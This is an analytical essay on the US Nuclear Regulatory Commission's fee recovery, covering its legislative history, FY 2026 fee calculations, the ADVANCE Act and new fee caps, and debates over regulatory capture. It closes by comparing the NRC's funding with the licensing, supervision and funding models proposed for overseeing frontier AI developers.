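# Nuclear Regulatory Commission fee recovery as an analogy for funding frontier AI oversight

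## How does the NRC recover its budget from the companies it regulates?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear industry, and since 1991 it has billed that industry for nearly its whole budget. Proposals to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often borrow from nuclear regulation. The NRC's more than thirty years of experience with fees can inform the debate over how to pay for that oversight.

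Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Up to five commissioners run the agency. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency regulates commercial power plants, research reactors, fuel factories and the radioactive materials that hospitals, universities and industrial firms use, as well as the transport, storage and disposal of nuclear waste. Its staff write safety rules, review licence applications, inspect sites, take enforcement action and do research. Anyone who holds an NRC licence is called a licensee, whether a utility with several reactors or a hospital that treats patients with radioactive material.

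### How the charges grew, 1952 to 2019

Fee recovery means charging regulated companies to offset the money Congress appropriates for their regulator. Its legal basis is the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which authorised federal agencies to charge for a service when they could identify who received it. Nuclear regulators did not issue a fee schedule until 1968, according to *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021), a history and critique of the fees written for an advocacy group that supports advanced reactors. Under that schedule, a company paid about $314,000 in 2020 dollars to license a large reactor. A new schedule in 1978 still recovered only about a fifth of the cost of licensing.

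The 1952 Act also had a built-in limit. Much of a regulator's work has no single customer: a rule that applies to every reactor, say, or research into how steam pipes corrode. The Atomic Energy Commission once tried to charge existing licensees a general fee anyway and had to refund it. A yearly charge on the whole industry needed a new statute, and Congress passed one in 1986, allowing the NRC to recover up to 33 percent of its budget. In December 1987 Congress raised the figure. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper from the following year gives the new requirement as "at least 45 percent", and collections in 1990 came to about that. The requirement was then due to fall back to 33 percent, or $157 million, for fiscal year (FY) 1991. (The US government's fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year.)

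Congress then tripled the share of its budget that the NRC had to recover through fees. The change was part of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA-90), a large deficit-reduction package negotiated with the President, which became law on November 5, five weeks into fiscal year (FY) 1991. According to the amendment notes in the US Code's *NRC user fees and annual charges* (2018), the Act required fees to equal an amount that "approximates 100 percent" of the NRC's budget authority, less any money from a separate federal fund for nuclear waste. Budget authority is the amount Congress permits an agency to commit in a fiscal year, and the NRC's was $465 million for FY 1991.

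The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; 100% Fee Recovery* (1991), the rule that put the Act into effect, described deficit reduction as a primary purpose of the legislation. The NRC cited this purpose in refusing to let licensees pay some of the new charges after the fiscal year had ended, since late payments would not reduce that year's deficit. Other licensees argued that the word "approximately" in the Act left room to spare them costs unrelated to them, such as the revenue the NRC gave up by exempting nonprofit universities. The NRC rejected this argument and read the word as covering only estimation errors, because the congressional negotiators had told it to recover even expenses it could not trace to any licensee or class of licensee.

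Congress did not base the NRC's fee arrangement on a theory of how to pay for good regulation. In March 1990, the leaders of the Senate committee that oversaw the NRC objected that higher fees would be "both impractical and inequitable", partly because nobody could reasonably relate them to services rendered. Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the legislative record and found relatively little discussion of how the fees might affect new reactor designs. Their organisation wants lower fees for applicants, but the NRC's own account of the Act's purpose also suggests that the arrangement did not begin as a plan for funding good regulation.

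The 90 percent figure sometimes attributed to the 1990 Act comes from later amendments. In 2000 Congress set the share of its budget that the NRC had to recover through fees at 98 percent for FY 2001, falling by two points a year to 90 percent for FY 2005. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review of that year's fees by Congress's audit agency, confirms the 94 percent rate for FY 2003. The reasoning was that the public should pay for the roughly one-tenth of the NRC's work, such as its international programmes, that served the public at large. In 2005 Congress made the 90 percent level permanent.

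Under a fixed ratio, Congress cannot increase taxpayer funding without also increasing what licensees pay. If licensees must supply 90 percent of the total, each additional $1 million from taxpayers requires another $9 million from licensees. A Senate committee complained about this in 2016, when it wanted the NRC to prepare for new kinds of reactor but did not want existing plants to pay for the preparation.

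The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* (NEIMA) of 2019 dropped the requirement that the NRC recover 90 percent of its budget. Since FY 2021 the NRC has had to recover about 100 percent of its budget authority after subtracting a list of excluded activities, which the law lets taxpayers fund instead of licensees. Congress can now add an activity to the list and fund it without changing anyone's fees. The overall fee burden hardly changed. In its first fee rule under the new law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) excluded $123.0 million out of $844.4 million, a little under 15 percent. The old law had also excluded some work, such as homeland security, before applying the 90 percent.

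### Where the money goes

The NRC does not get to spend the fees it collects. All its funding comes from Congress, according to the agency's own explainer, *General Questions about NRC Fees*. Congress appropriates the full budget, and the NRC spends from that appropriation. Over the same year, the NRC bills its licensees and passes the receipts to the US Treasury, which bears the net cost of only the excluded activities.

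Licensees fund the NRC's budget, and Congress decides how much the NRC may spend. The NRC gains nothing by billing one company more for a review, because each extra dollar reduces what it must collect from licensees as a group by a dollar. If a company doesn't pay an invoice, the NRC can still pay its inspectors because Congress has already provided the money for their salaries.

Congress has not always given the NRC the full budget requested for it, even though that budget costs the Treasury little on net. Gilbert and colleagues found that in the five years to about 2020, Congress consistently gave the NRC between $32 million and $69 million less than the administration had requested. For FY 2026, the request and the final appropriation were both $971.5 million.

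Licensees learn their final fees late because the NRC cannot set them until Congress has set the budget. For FY 2026, the appropriation became law on January 23, 2026, and the fee rule took effect on August 17, six weeks before the fiscal year ended. Reactor operators have a fair idea of the amount well before then, however. The NRC had published an estimate of $5.540 million per reactor with its budget request, and the final fee was $14,000 higher.

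### The bill for FY 2026

The NRC charges two kinds of fee. A service fee pays for work done for one identifiable applicant or licensee, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, and the NRC usually bills it by the hour. The rules for it are in Part 170 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An annual fee, under Part 171, is a yearly charge on licensees that recovers whatever the service fees do not. It is a remainder, and the sum is short:

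annual fees = budget authority − excluded activities − service fees

In its fee rule for FY 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) started from $971.5 million, took off $152.6 million for excluded activities and an expected $188.2 million in service fees, and arrived at about $630.7 million. Small adjustments for invoices that licensees pay late bring the final figure to $630.6 million. Set beside two earlier years, before those adjustments, the numbers look like this:

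| $ million | FY 2021 | FY 2025 | FY 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget authority | 844.4 | 944.1 | 971.5 |
| Excluded activities | 123.0 | 137.1 | 152.6 |
| Service fees (estimate) | 190.6 | 205.4 | 188.2 |
| Annual fees | 530.8 | 601.6 | 630.7 |
| Fees as share of budget | 85% | 85% | 84% |
| Service fees as share of all fees | 26% | 25% | 23% |

Fees cover about 84 percent of the NRC's budget, but less than a quarter of the fee money pays for work done for a particular company. The rest is more like a membership charge for being in the industry.

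Half of the excluded money in FY 2026, $76.4 million, goes to what the NRC calls fee-relief activities. These include the exemption for nonprofit educational institutions ($13.7 million), discounts for small businesses ($10.4 million), and help for the states that license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC ($14.2 million). NEIMA lets the commissioners identify these activities, so the NRC has some control over how its budget is divided between licensees and taxpayers, but not over the total. In FY 2026 it used that discretion to broaden a category originally for facilities that make medical isotopes, which grew from $1.3 million to $7.5 million.

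Power reactors pay most of the annual fees. The NRC allocated $682.4 million of its budget to them and subtracted the $158.6 million it expected to bill them and reactor applicants in service fees. After adding a few small shared costs, it divided the resulting $527.6 million equally among 95 operating reactors, regardless of size, for $5.554 million each. Every reactor also pays $325,000 for the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning. A typical medical licensee, by contrast, pays $23,300 a year.

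Because the annual fee is a remainder, it changes for reasons unrelated to the reactor paying it. The NRC expected service fees from the reactor class to fall by $15.5 million in FY 2026, partly because its staff had become faster at reviewing licence renewals and had finished a large design review, and partly because of a government shutdown. The budget did not fall to match, so that shortfall alone adds about $163,000 to the annual fee for each of the 95 reactors. The fee also depends on how many reactors share the cost. The Palisades plant in Michigan's return to operation raised the number from 94 to 95, and without it each of the others would have owed about $59,000 more.

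One stated purpose of NEIMA was to avoid unfairly burdening existing licensees when other reactors close early. The Act caps the annual fee for an operating reactor at the FY 2015 amount, adjusted for inflation. In FY 2026 the cap was $6.537 million, almost $1 million above the actual fee. If the total charged to the fleet stayed at $527.6 million, the number of reactors could fall from 95 to 81 without the fee exceeding the cap. The cap applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the commissioners can waive it for a year by telling Congress in writing that it may compromise the agency's safety and security mission.

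### The hourly rate

The NRC charges service fees at an hourly rate, which rose from $318 to $337 in FY 2026. To set the rate, the NRC adds up three costs: the pay and benefits of staff who work directly on safety programmes ($361.3 million), support for those programmes ($115.3 million), and agency-wide overhead such as computing, rent and the inspector general ($312.3 million). It then divides the total, $788.9 million, by the hours its direct staff can be expected to work, which is 2,343,090 hours (1,582.1 full-time posts at 1,481 hours each). The NRC generally bills for outside contractors separately.

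About $154 of the $337 hourly rate pays for the person doing the review. The other $183 pays for support and overhead, which is why the rate rose as staff left. The NRC lost about 121 direct posts compared with FY 2025, mostly through the Deferred Resignation Program (a 2025 offer to federal employees to resign but keep full pay for a set period) and other voluntary departures. A smaller part of the drop came from an accounting change that removed staff on international work from the calculation. The NRC also expected slightly fewer working hours from each person who stayed. Total costs in the calculation fell by 3.3 percent, but hours fell by almost 9 percent.

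Agency-wide overhead barely changed, falling from $313.8 million to $312.3 million. Spreading it over fewer hours accounts for roughly $11 of the $19 increase in the hourly rate. A regulator that recovers its full costs by the hour will tend to see its rate rise whenever it loses reviewers faster than it cuts spending on buildings and software.

### What the ADVANCE Act changed

The US Congress last revised the fee law in the *Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2024*, or ADVANCE Act. Its three fee provisions, all in force since October 1, 2025, each move costs from licensees to taxpayers, though the amounts differ considerably.

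Section 101 excludes the NRC's international work, such as export licensing and cooperation with foreign regulators, from fee recovery. This work came to $20.6 million in FY 2026, but licensees were already spared most of that cost because the NRC had been treating international activities as fee relief. That relief was $31.4 million in FY 2025 and fell to $1.7 million once the exclusion began. The exclusion mainly gives licensees more certainty, since only Congress can withdraw it, whereas the commissioners could have withdrawn the earlier relief.

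Section 204 excludes from fee recovery the cost of reviewing early site permits, which approve a reactor's location in advance, for applicants who want to demonstrate an advanced reactor on a Department of Energy site or at critical national security infrastructure. This exclusion seems to have cost nothing so far, since the other two provisions account for the whole $40.0 million that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed under the ADVANCE Act for FY 2026.

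Section 201 lets companies that are applying, or preparing to apply, to license an advanced reactor pay a reduced hourly rate that covers only the pay and benefits of the reactor safety staff. An advanced reactor is a fission reactor or fusion machine with significant improvements over the commercial reactors under construction when NEIMA became law in January 2019. The NRC calculates the reduced rate by dividing $282.8 million by 1,831,405 hours, which gives $154 an hour, less than half the standard rate.

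Suppose a review takes 10,000 hours of staff time. The applicant would owe $3.37 million at the full rate of $337 an hour, but owes $1.54 million at the discounted rate of $154. Taxpayers cover the $1.83 million difference because Congress made the unbilled overhead an excluded activity. If the NRC added it to the annual fee instead, the owners of existing reactors would pay it. The NRC set aside $19.4 million for the discount in FY 2026. At $183 an hour, that would cover about 106,000 hours of staff time, or a year's work for about 70 reviewers.

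The discount lowers the hourly rate but doesn't limit the number of hours billed, which can be large. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total fees for two recent reactor design certifications at between $45 million and $70 million each, all charged at full rates and due before the designs had earned anything. The NRC tried to address this in its FY 2026 fee rule by establishing fixed caps on the service fees for a review.

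Some of the relief is temporary. The lower rate for companies still preparing an application ends on September 30, 2030, while the rate for those that have applied has no end date. A separate NEIMA exclusion, worth $19.2 million in FY 2026, covers the cost of writing the rules and building the expertise that advanced reactors need. It lapses on January 1, 2031, and unless Congress renews it, licensees will pay for whatever remains of that work.

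## Has dependence on fees changed how the NRC behaves?

Watchdog groups say the NRC goes easy on the companies it regulates, while reactor developers and their allies say it is slow, expensive and unready for new technology. Fees could plausibly contribute to all of these faults, but the history supports some of the accusations much better than others.

### Is the NRC lenient towards the companies that pay?

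A utility can't deprive the NRC of funds by refusing to pay its fees, because the agency spends money that Congress has already appropriated. This weakens the simple version of the argument that fees make the NRC lenient, which is that a regulator funded by its licensees will hesitate to upset them.

A better version of the argument is that fees give the NRC's staff a stake in the industry's survival. Most of the fee money comes from fewer than a hundred reactors. If strict enforcement made some of them too expensive to run, their owners would close them, and the remaining owners would face higher annual fees and press Congress for a smaller NRC. However, the staff of any specialised regulator have a stake in their industry's survival, because even a tax-funded agency would find it hard to justify its budget with nothing left to regulate.

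There is evidence that the NRC has been lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critique by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, looked at 62 high-priority safety problems that affected more than one plant and found that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of them without requiring operators to change anything. It also quoted a commissioner who knew of no other agency "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities". But the commissioner said this in 1985, a year before Congress first authorised a yearly charge on the whole industry.

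The Kemeny report, written by the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, described an NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given safety primary consideration. Once the NRC labelled a safety problem "generic", meaning that it applied to several plants, it could license another plant without solving the problem. One serving commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Fees at the time recovered only about a fifth of the cost of licensing, and the report instead blamed a promotional philosophy left over from the Atomic Energy Commission.

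Enforcement also did not soften as fees rose. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of NRC reform for the nonprofit Energy Innovation Reform Project, reports eight times as many NRC fines in 1987 as in 1978. Three Mile Island is the obvious reason, but the share of the NRC's budget paid by the industry was growing over the same years. In 1994, when fees covered nearly the whole budget, several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the NRC. In its survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. The utilities had an interest in that result, but one would not expect this complaint about a regulator the industry had captured.

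The NRC's Inspector General has criticised it both for being too strict and for being too lenient. In 1997 the office said that, after a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the agency had enforced every rule so strictly that attention shifted to matters of little safety significance. In 2002 it accused the agency of putting a company's finances ahead of a safety inspection.

That second case concerned Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. The nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel can crack, and in August 2001 the NRC advised plants at high risk of this to inspect theirs by December 31. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, then agreed in late November to let it run until February 16 with extra precautions. On March 7, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered a "pineapple-sized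 cavity" in the steel lid. GAO (2004) described this as the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy had largely driven the delay. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, also blamed a management culture that put the company's financial concerns first. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the commissioners, who unanimously rejected four of the five findings and accepted the other only in part. The staff had unanimously agreed that the nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern over those few weeks, and the inspection found cracks of the size and type they had predicted. The staff had not known about the cavity, which was a separate problem. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented their reasoning sooner and understood the extra precautions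 better.

Even if the Inspector General was right about the motive, fees don't explain it. None of the five findings mentions fees. The Inspector General connected the concern for FirstEnergy's finances to the NRC's performance goal of reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, which a taxpayer-funded agency could also adopt. FirstEnergy also owed its annual licence fee whether or not the reactor was running in January, so an earlier shutdown would not have cost the NRC anything.

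### The 1998 budget threat

Congress has put more visible pressure on the NRC than any fee-payer has. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it based its oversight more on measured performance and estimated risk, and less on compliance with detailed rules.

Shirley Ann Jackson's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), issued the day before the Senate Appropriations Committee took up the proposal, estimated that the NRC would lose over 700 of its 2,934 staff. More than 500 of them would come from power plant oversight, nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for reactor safety. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, later called June 4, 1998 "the day the NRC even stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator" (quoted in San Onofre Safety's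 *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget*, 2012).

Congress did not go that far. In a letter to Congress that year, the NRC estimated that the Senate's bill would force it to cut about 170 posts by the end of FY 2000, and said it was cutting back reactor inspections and some safety research. The agency also suspended its system for assessing plants. After consulting the industry and running pilots at eight reactors, it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, under which it grades each problem by its significance for safety and adjusts its response to match.

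The industry may have been getting its way through Congress. Jackson's first impression was that many of the committee's criticisms were "longstanding nuclear power industry issues". The industry also had access to Senate staff who dealt with the NRC. Public Citizen's *Senate Oversight Hearing on NRC is a Fraud* (1998) reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had provided two trips for the counsel of another Senate committee, which held an oversight hearing on the NRC that July.

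However, the outcome may not have been simply a victory for industry. The NRC had formally encouraged the use of risk estimates in 1995, and Jackson told Domenici that it was already developing the approach he wanted. A former director of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum's organisation, later praised the new oversight process. The Senate was also divided. At the July hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut saw no reason to conclude that the NRC overregulated, and people in his state had feared that it regulated too little.

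Influence through Congress still explains the episode much better than influence through payment, because Congress could cut the NRC's budget and licensees could not. But fee recovery gave licensees a direct financial reason to want a smaller regulator. Fees then covered nearly the whole budget, so almost every dollar Congress cut would have come off the industry's bills. Taxpayers would have saved almost nothing, but they had no organised lobby to defend the safety work they would lose.

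### Does billing by the hour reward slow reviews?

Complaints about slow reviews are just as old. At the July 1998 hearing, Senator James Inhofe said that transferring a licence between two subsidiaries of one company had taken four and a half years, although the managers and staff stayed the same. A company had spent seven years and $30 million trying to license a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana before giving up.

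Hourly billing could plausibly slow NRC reviews, since each extra hour increases the applicant's bill. In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and called for fixed deadlines backed by limits on fees, which implies that open-ended billing is part of the problem.

The fee formula doesn't support the idea that the NRC profits from delay. If its staff spend an extra 1,000 hours on a review at the full rate of $337 an hour, the applicant pays another $337,000, but the NRC's budget for the year doesn't change. The payment instead lowers the annual fee of each of the 95 operating reactors by about $3,500, so any financial gain goes to the applicant's future competitors.

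Over several years the incentive is less clear. Expected workload affects how much money the NRC requests, and the agency attributed its $27.4 million budget increase for FY 2026 mainly to advanced-reactor work and the cost of an office move. A manager with a long queue of reviews can make a stronger case for more staff. Hourly billing also means that the applicant, not the agency, pays when a review overruns. I expect this to make an agency careless about time more often than deliberately slow.

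Reviews were already slowing before fees became substantial. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, as the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half. More recently, the NRC billed by the hour for its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming, and still finished in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 percent under budget.

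Applicants and licensees have a stronger complaint about unpredictable bills. GAO interviewed 11 licensees for its 2020 audit, too few to represent them all, and some said their invoices were larger than expected. Regulatory actions could take years, and three of the licensees said project managers did not always update them on progress. One NRC office routinely warned licensees when it expected to exceed the estimated hours by more than 25 percent, but the other two offices GAO examined had no policy on progress updates. The NRC had published typical costs for common types of work, but some of these estimates did not make clear whether they included project management, which could account for about two-thirds of the hours billed. GAO also credited the NRC with improvements, including clearer invoices and electronic billing.

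### The fixed fee caps

The fee caps that the NRC introduced to carry out Executive Order 14300 address this unpredictability. Since October 1, 2026, each type of review that ends in a final safety evaluation has had a maximum service fee. The NRC calculates this maximum from the hours and contractor costs of past reviews, adjusted for expected gains in efficiency. When the agency accepts a complete application, it can also set a lower cap for that review. Fees for work before an application remain uncapped.

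The NRC can raise a fee cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that will cause substantial delay or require significantly more work. A government shutdown doesn't count. If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, the NRC must keep working and may not charge the excess to the applicant or add it to other licensees' annual fees. The agency says the law allows this because it has to recover only "approximately 100 percent" of the relevant budget and can designate some activities for fee relief. Presumably taxpayers would cover the difference.

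Some commenters on the proposal warned that the caps would distort the NRC's behaviour. Staff might avoid work that could push a review over its limit, and applicants might respond slowly, knowing that their bill could not exceed the cap. The NRC disagreed. It expects the caps to make staff identify important safety issues early and manage reviews more tightly, and the exception for applicant failure to give companies a reason to cooperate. The caps have been in force for about two months, too short a time to tell who is right.

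The penalty for exceeding a cap is weaker than it looks, because an overrun would cost the Treasury money without reducing the agency's spending for the year. The pressure on managers therefore comes mainly from having to explain the overrun.

The NRC may also be able to get around the caps by delaying its acceptance of applications. Some commenters wanted the cap to cover work from the day a company submits its application, but the NRC chose the day it accepts the application as complete, because it can't estimate the work before then. Longstreth and colleagues warn that short-staffed agencies elsewhere have responded to tight deadlines by delaying the official start of their reviews. The NRC says it will track the speed of its acceptance reviews separately. It also plans to set fixed deadlines for decisions in a later rule, and would stop charging service fees once a deadline had passed,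 unless the applicant caused the delay.

### Do fees leave the NRC unprepared for new reactors?

The most developed case against the fees comes from advocates of new reactors. Gilbert and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance in 2021, reported that the NRC's budget had fallen by more than 30 percent since the mid-2010s and its staff by 25 percent, as plants closed and applications dwindled. They argued that an agency funded by fees struggles to hire and train people for reactor designs not yet submitted, because there is no applicant to bill and existing licensees don't want to pay for their future competitors.

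The first applicant with a new reactor design pays for much of the work NRC staff do to figure out which rules, written for large water-cooled reactors, apply to it. Later applicants benefit from that work without paying for it. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that NuScale, a developer of small reactors, faced licensing fees for one design equal to at least 10 to 15 years of annual fees for an operating plant. Fees are a small part of a reactor's lifetime cost, but a start-up has to pay them years before it earns anything.

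Longstreth and colleagues took this argument further in July 2026, urging Congress to fund the NRC through general appropriations and to reduce or eliminate application fees, so that nuclear developers would not face higher review costs than other energy companies. They acknowledged that fees help weed out frivolous or premature applications, and proposed that the NRC use published criteria to decide which applications deserve priority. They expected the change to be politically difficult while Congress is trying to reduce the deficit.

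The claim about first applicants seems sound to me, and it is the main reason to subsidise early reviews, as the ADVANCE Act now does with its reduced hourly rate. The claim that fees prevent preparation is weaker, because the NRC has prepared for a wave of reactors while relying on fees. Longstreth and colleagues report that its annual budget rose from $669 million to over $1 billion between 2005 and 2010, and its staff from 3,100 to over 4,000. GAO confirms that the agency was hiring ahead of an expected surge in applications, and that fees rose as a result. Congress approved the spending, and licensees paid most of it.

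The expected surge did not happen. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but the recession held down demand for electricity, cheap shale gas made nuclear power less competitive, and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan revived fears about safety. Nine reactors closed between January 2013 and January 2020, and only one opened. The NRC's later cuts followed that decline in its workload. A taxpayer-funded regulator might have kept more of its specialists during the decline, but only if Congress had chosen to pay them.

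Gilbert and colleagues also noted that, as of April 2021, no reactor whose construction the NRC had approved since the 1990 fee law had begun operating. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. The long gap is poor evidence against fees because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors after 1978, twelve years before the law, as construction costs rose and growth in demand slowed. Fees also did not deter the applications of the 2000s. Gilbert and colleagues attributed the lack of new plants to broader economic problems, and argued only that the fee system's ability to support a rapid expansion was unproven.

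None of this evidence isolates the effect of fees. A study could try to isolate it by comparing the NRC's enforcement, review times and staffing before and after changes in the share of its budget it had to recover through fees. The best opportunity is the 1991 jump from about 45 percent to about 100 percent, because the reductions from 2001 to 2005 were only two percentage points a year and the 2019 law barely changed the overall fee burden. Even the 1991 jump would be hard to interpret, because it affected a single agency whose work also changed with accidents, energy prices and politics.

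### Fee funding and political independence

In 2025 the White House took much tighter control of the NRC. Executive Order 14215 gave a White House office the power to review the NRC's proposed rules, which ended the agency's practice of showing draft text to the public early. Executive Order 14300 required a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations within 18 months, along with staff cuts outside reactor licensing. President Trump also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

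The remaining commissioners understood that they could be fired too. E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions* reported that the chairman, David Wright, did not directly answer whether he would lose his job over a decision the administration disliked. He said he would stand by the "right decision". Seven employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, were then working at the NRC, and Wright said one had experience at a nuclear plant. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, feared that Hanson's firing and the team's presence would weaken public support for the industry.

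Licensees were covering about 85 percent of the NRC's budget at the time, but this did not protect the commissioners from being fired. A President who can fire a commissioner doesn't need to cut the agency's budget to put pressure on it. Letting the NRC keep and spend its own fees would not have saved Hanson's job either, although it would have made a budget threat like Domenici's much harder to carry out.

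## What do AI oversight proposals take from nuclear regulation, and who would pay?

A company needs an NRC licence before it can run a reactor. The agency then supervises the plant for as long as it operates, with inspectors working on site, and the industry pays most of the cost. Proposals for overseeing frontier AI often borrow the licences and the close supervision, but their models for funding are the regulators of medicines, auditors and stockbrokers. None of the plans described below that discuss funding in detail cites the NRC's fees, so the idea that AI companies should pay for oversight as nuclear companies do is more often implied than argued for.

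### Licences before training or release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, raised the possibility of requiring licenses to release the most capable AI models, and perhaps to develop them. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "licensing or registration requirements" to the Senate, as quoted in *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

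*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for US policymakers from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a fuller licensing plan. A developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To get one, it would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks, including how to shut it down. Large data centres would need a second kind of licence and would have to check their customers' identities. Companies building products on a licensed model would need a third kind. The President would nominate the regulator's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, as at the NRC, but ControlAI's example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

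*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A company planning a very large model would need permission before training it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would check the results and then set conditions for the model's use.

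By July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies had each chosen an existing body as a template for AI oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the FAA, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only Altman's template is a nuclear agency, and member governments, not nuclear companies, fund its regular budget.

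### Resident inspectors and continuous supervision

The NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants they oversee, are an obvious example for anyone who wants regulators inside AI companies, but their physical presence may be the least transferable part of the arrangement. A reactor inspector needs to see pipes and valves, while an AI supervisor could read test results, internal reports and logs of a model's output remotely. Close study of a model's inner workings is an exception, because it would probably be safer to do at the company's offices than on a copy the regulator took away.

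The more useful idea is to have the same officials follow a company all year and let them ask for whatever they need. Bank regulators already work like this. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors of large banks receive reports as often as daily, meet managers regularly and investigate further when something looks wrong. A bank's risks can change quickly between scheduled inspections, and its supervisors work mostly with documents and data. Finance is therefore a better comparison for AI than nuclear power, even though it is more natural to picture an AI catastrophe as a reactor accident.

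In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces supervision to banking and lists nuclear power, aviation, food and drugs among the other industries that use it. Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set size, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could interview staff, read internal documents and observe meetings. They might begin with informal advice, and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found serious risks.

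This gives officials a lot of discretion. The longer article behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervision is justified only where no other kind of regulation would work, and argues that frontier AI meets that test. The approach also fits with *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that the law should regulate large developers as companies rather than regulate particular models.

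Supervisors who spend years with one company may start to see things its way. Wills considers this risk especially high where companies can pay much more than the government. Possible defences include rotating supervisors between companies every few years and making them wait before taking a job at one they supervised.

Assigning a team to every company is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. Regulators in industries like finance usually cover the expense with fees on the firms they supervise. This is about the closest parallel to the NRC's fees in the argument for continuous supervision, and the example is again finance. Wills does not say who would pay. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also calls for close oversight of developers and for urgently building up regulators' capacity,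 which would require funding.

### Which funding models do the proposals name?

The bodies that AI proposals cite differ from the NRC in who pays, who controls the budget, or both.

| Body | Who pays | Who decides how much it may spend |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Mostly its licensees | Congress |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Taxpayers, and companies whose products it regulates | Congress |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors | Public companies and brokerage firms | Its board, with the SEC's approval |
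| FINRA | Mostly the brokerage firms it regulates | Its board, under SEC oversight |

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products. By 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of the agency's $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products, according to *Certified Safe*. ControlAI suggests funding an AI regulator in a similar way, "to align incentives and to ensure prompt regulatory action", and links to the FDA's fees for generic drugs.

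The FDA is a better precedent than the NRC for anyone who wants fees to speed up decisions. Congress introduced drug industry fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency negotiates goals for review times with companies when the fees come up for renewal. The NRC's fees began as a way to reduce the deficit.

*Certified Safe* is more tentative about fees. It suggests that they could subsidise small companies going through the approval process but might encourage regulatory capture. It also says that an AI regulator would probably need much less money than the FDA, which oversees about 30,000 medical products.

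*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses in more detail who should choose the evaluator. Independent verification organisations are licensed private bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The paper argues that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, which rewards evaluators for being lenient. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another.

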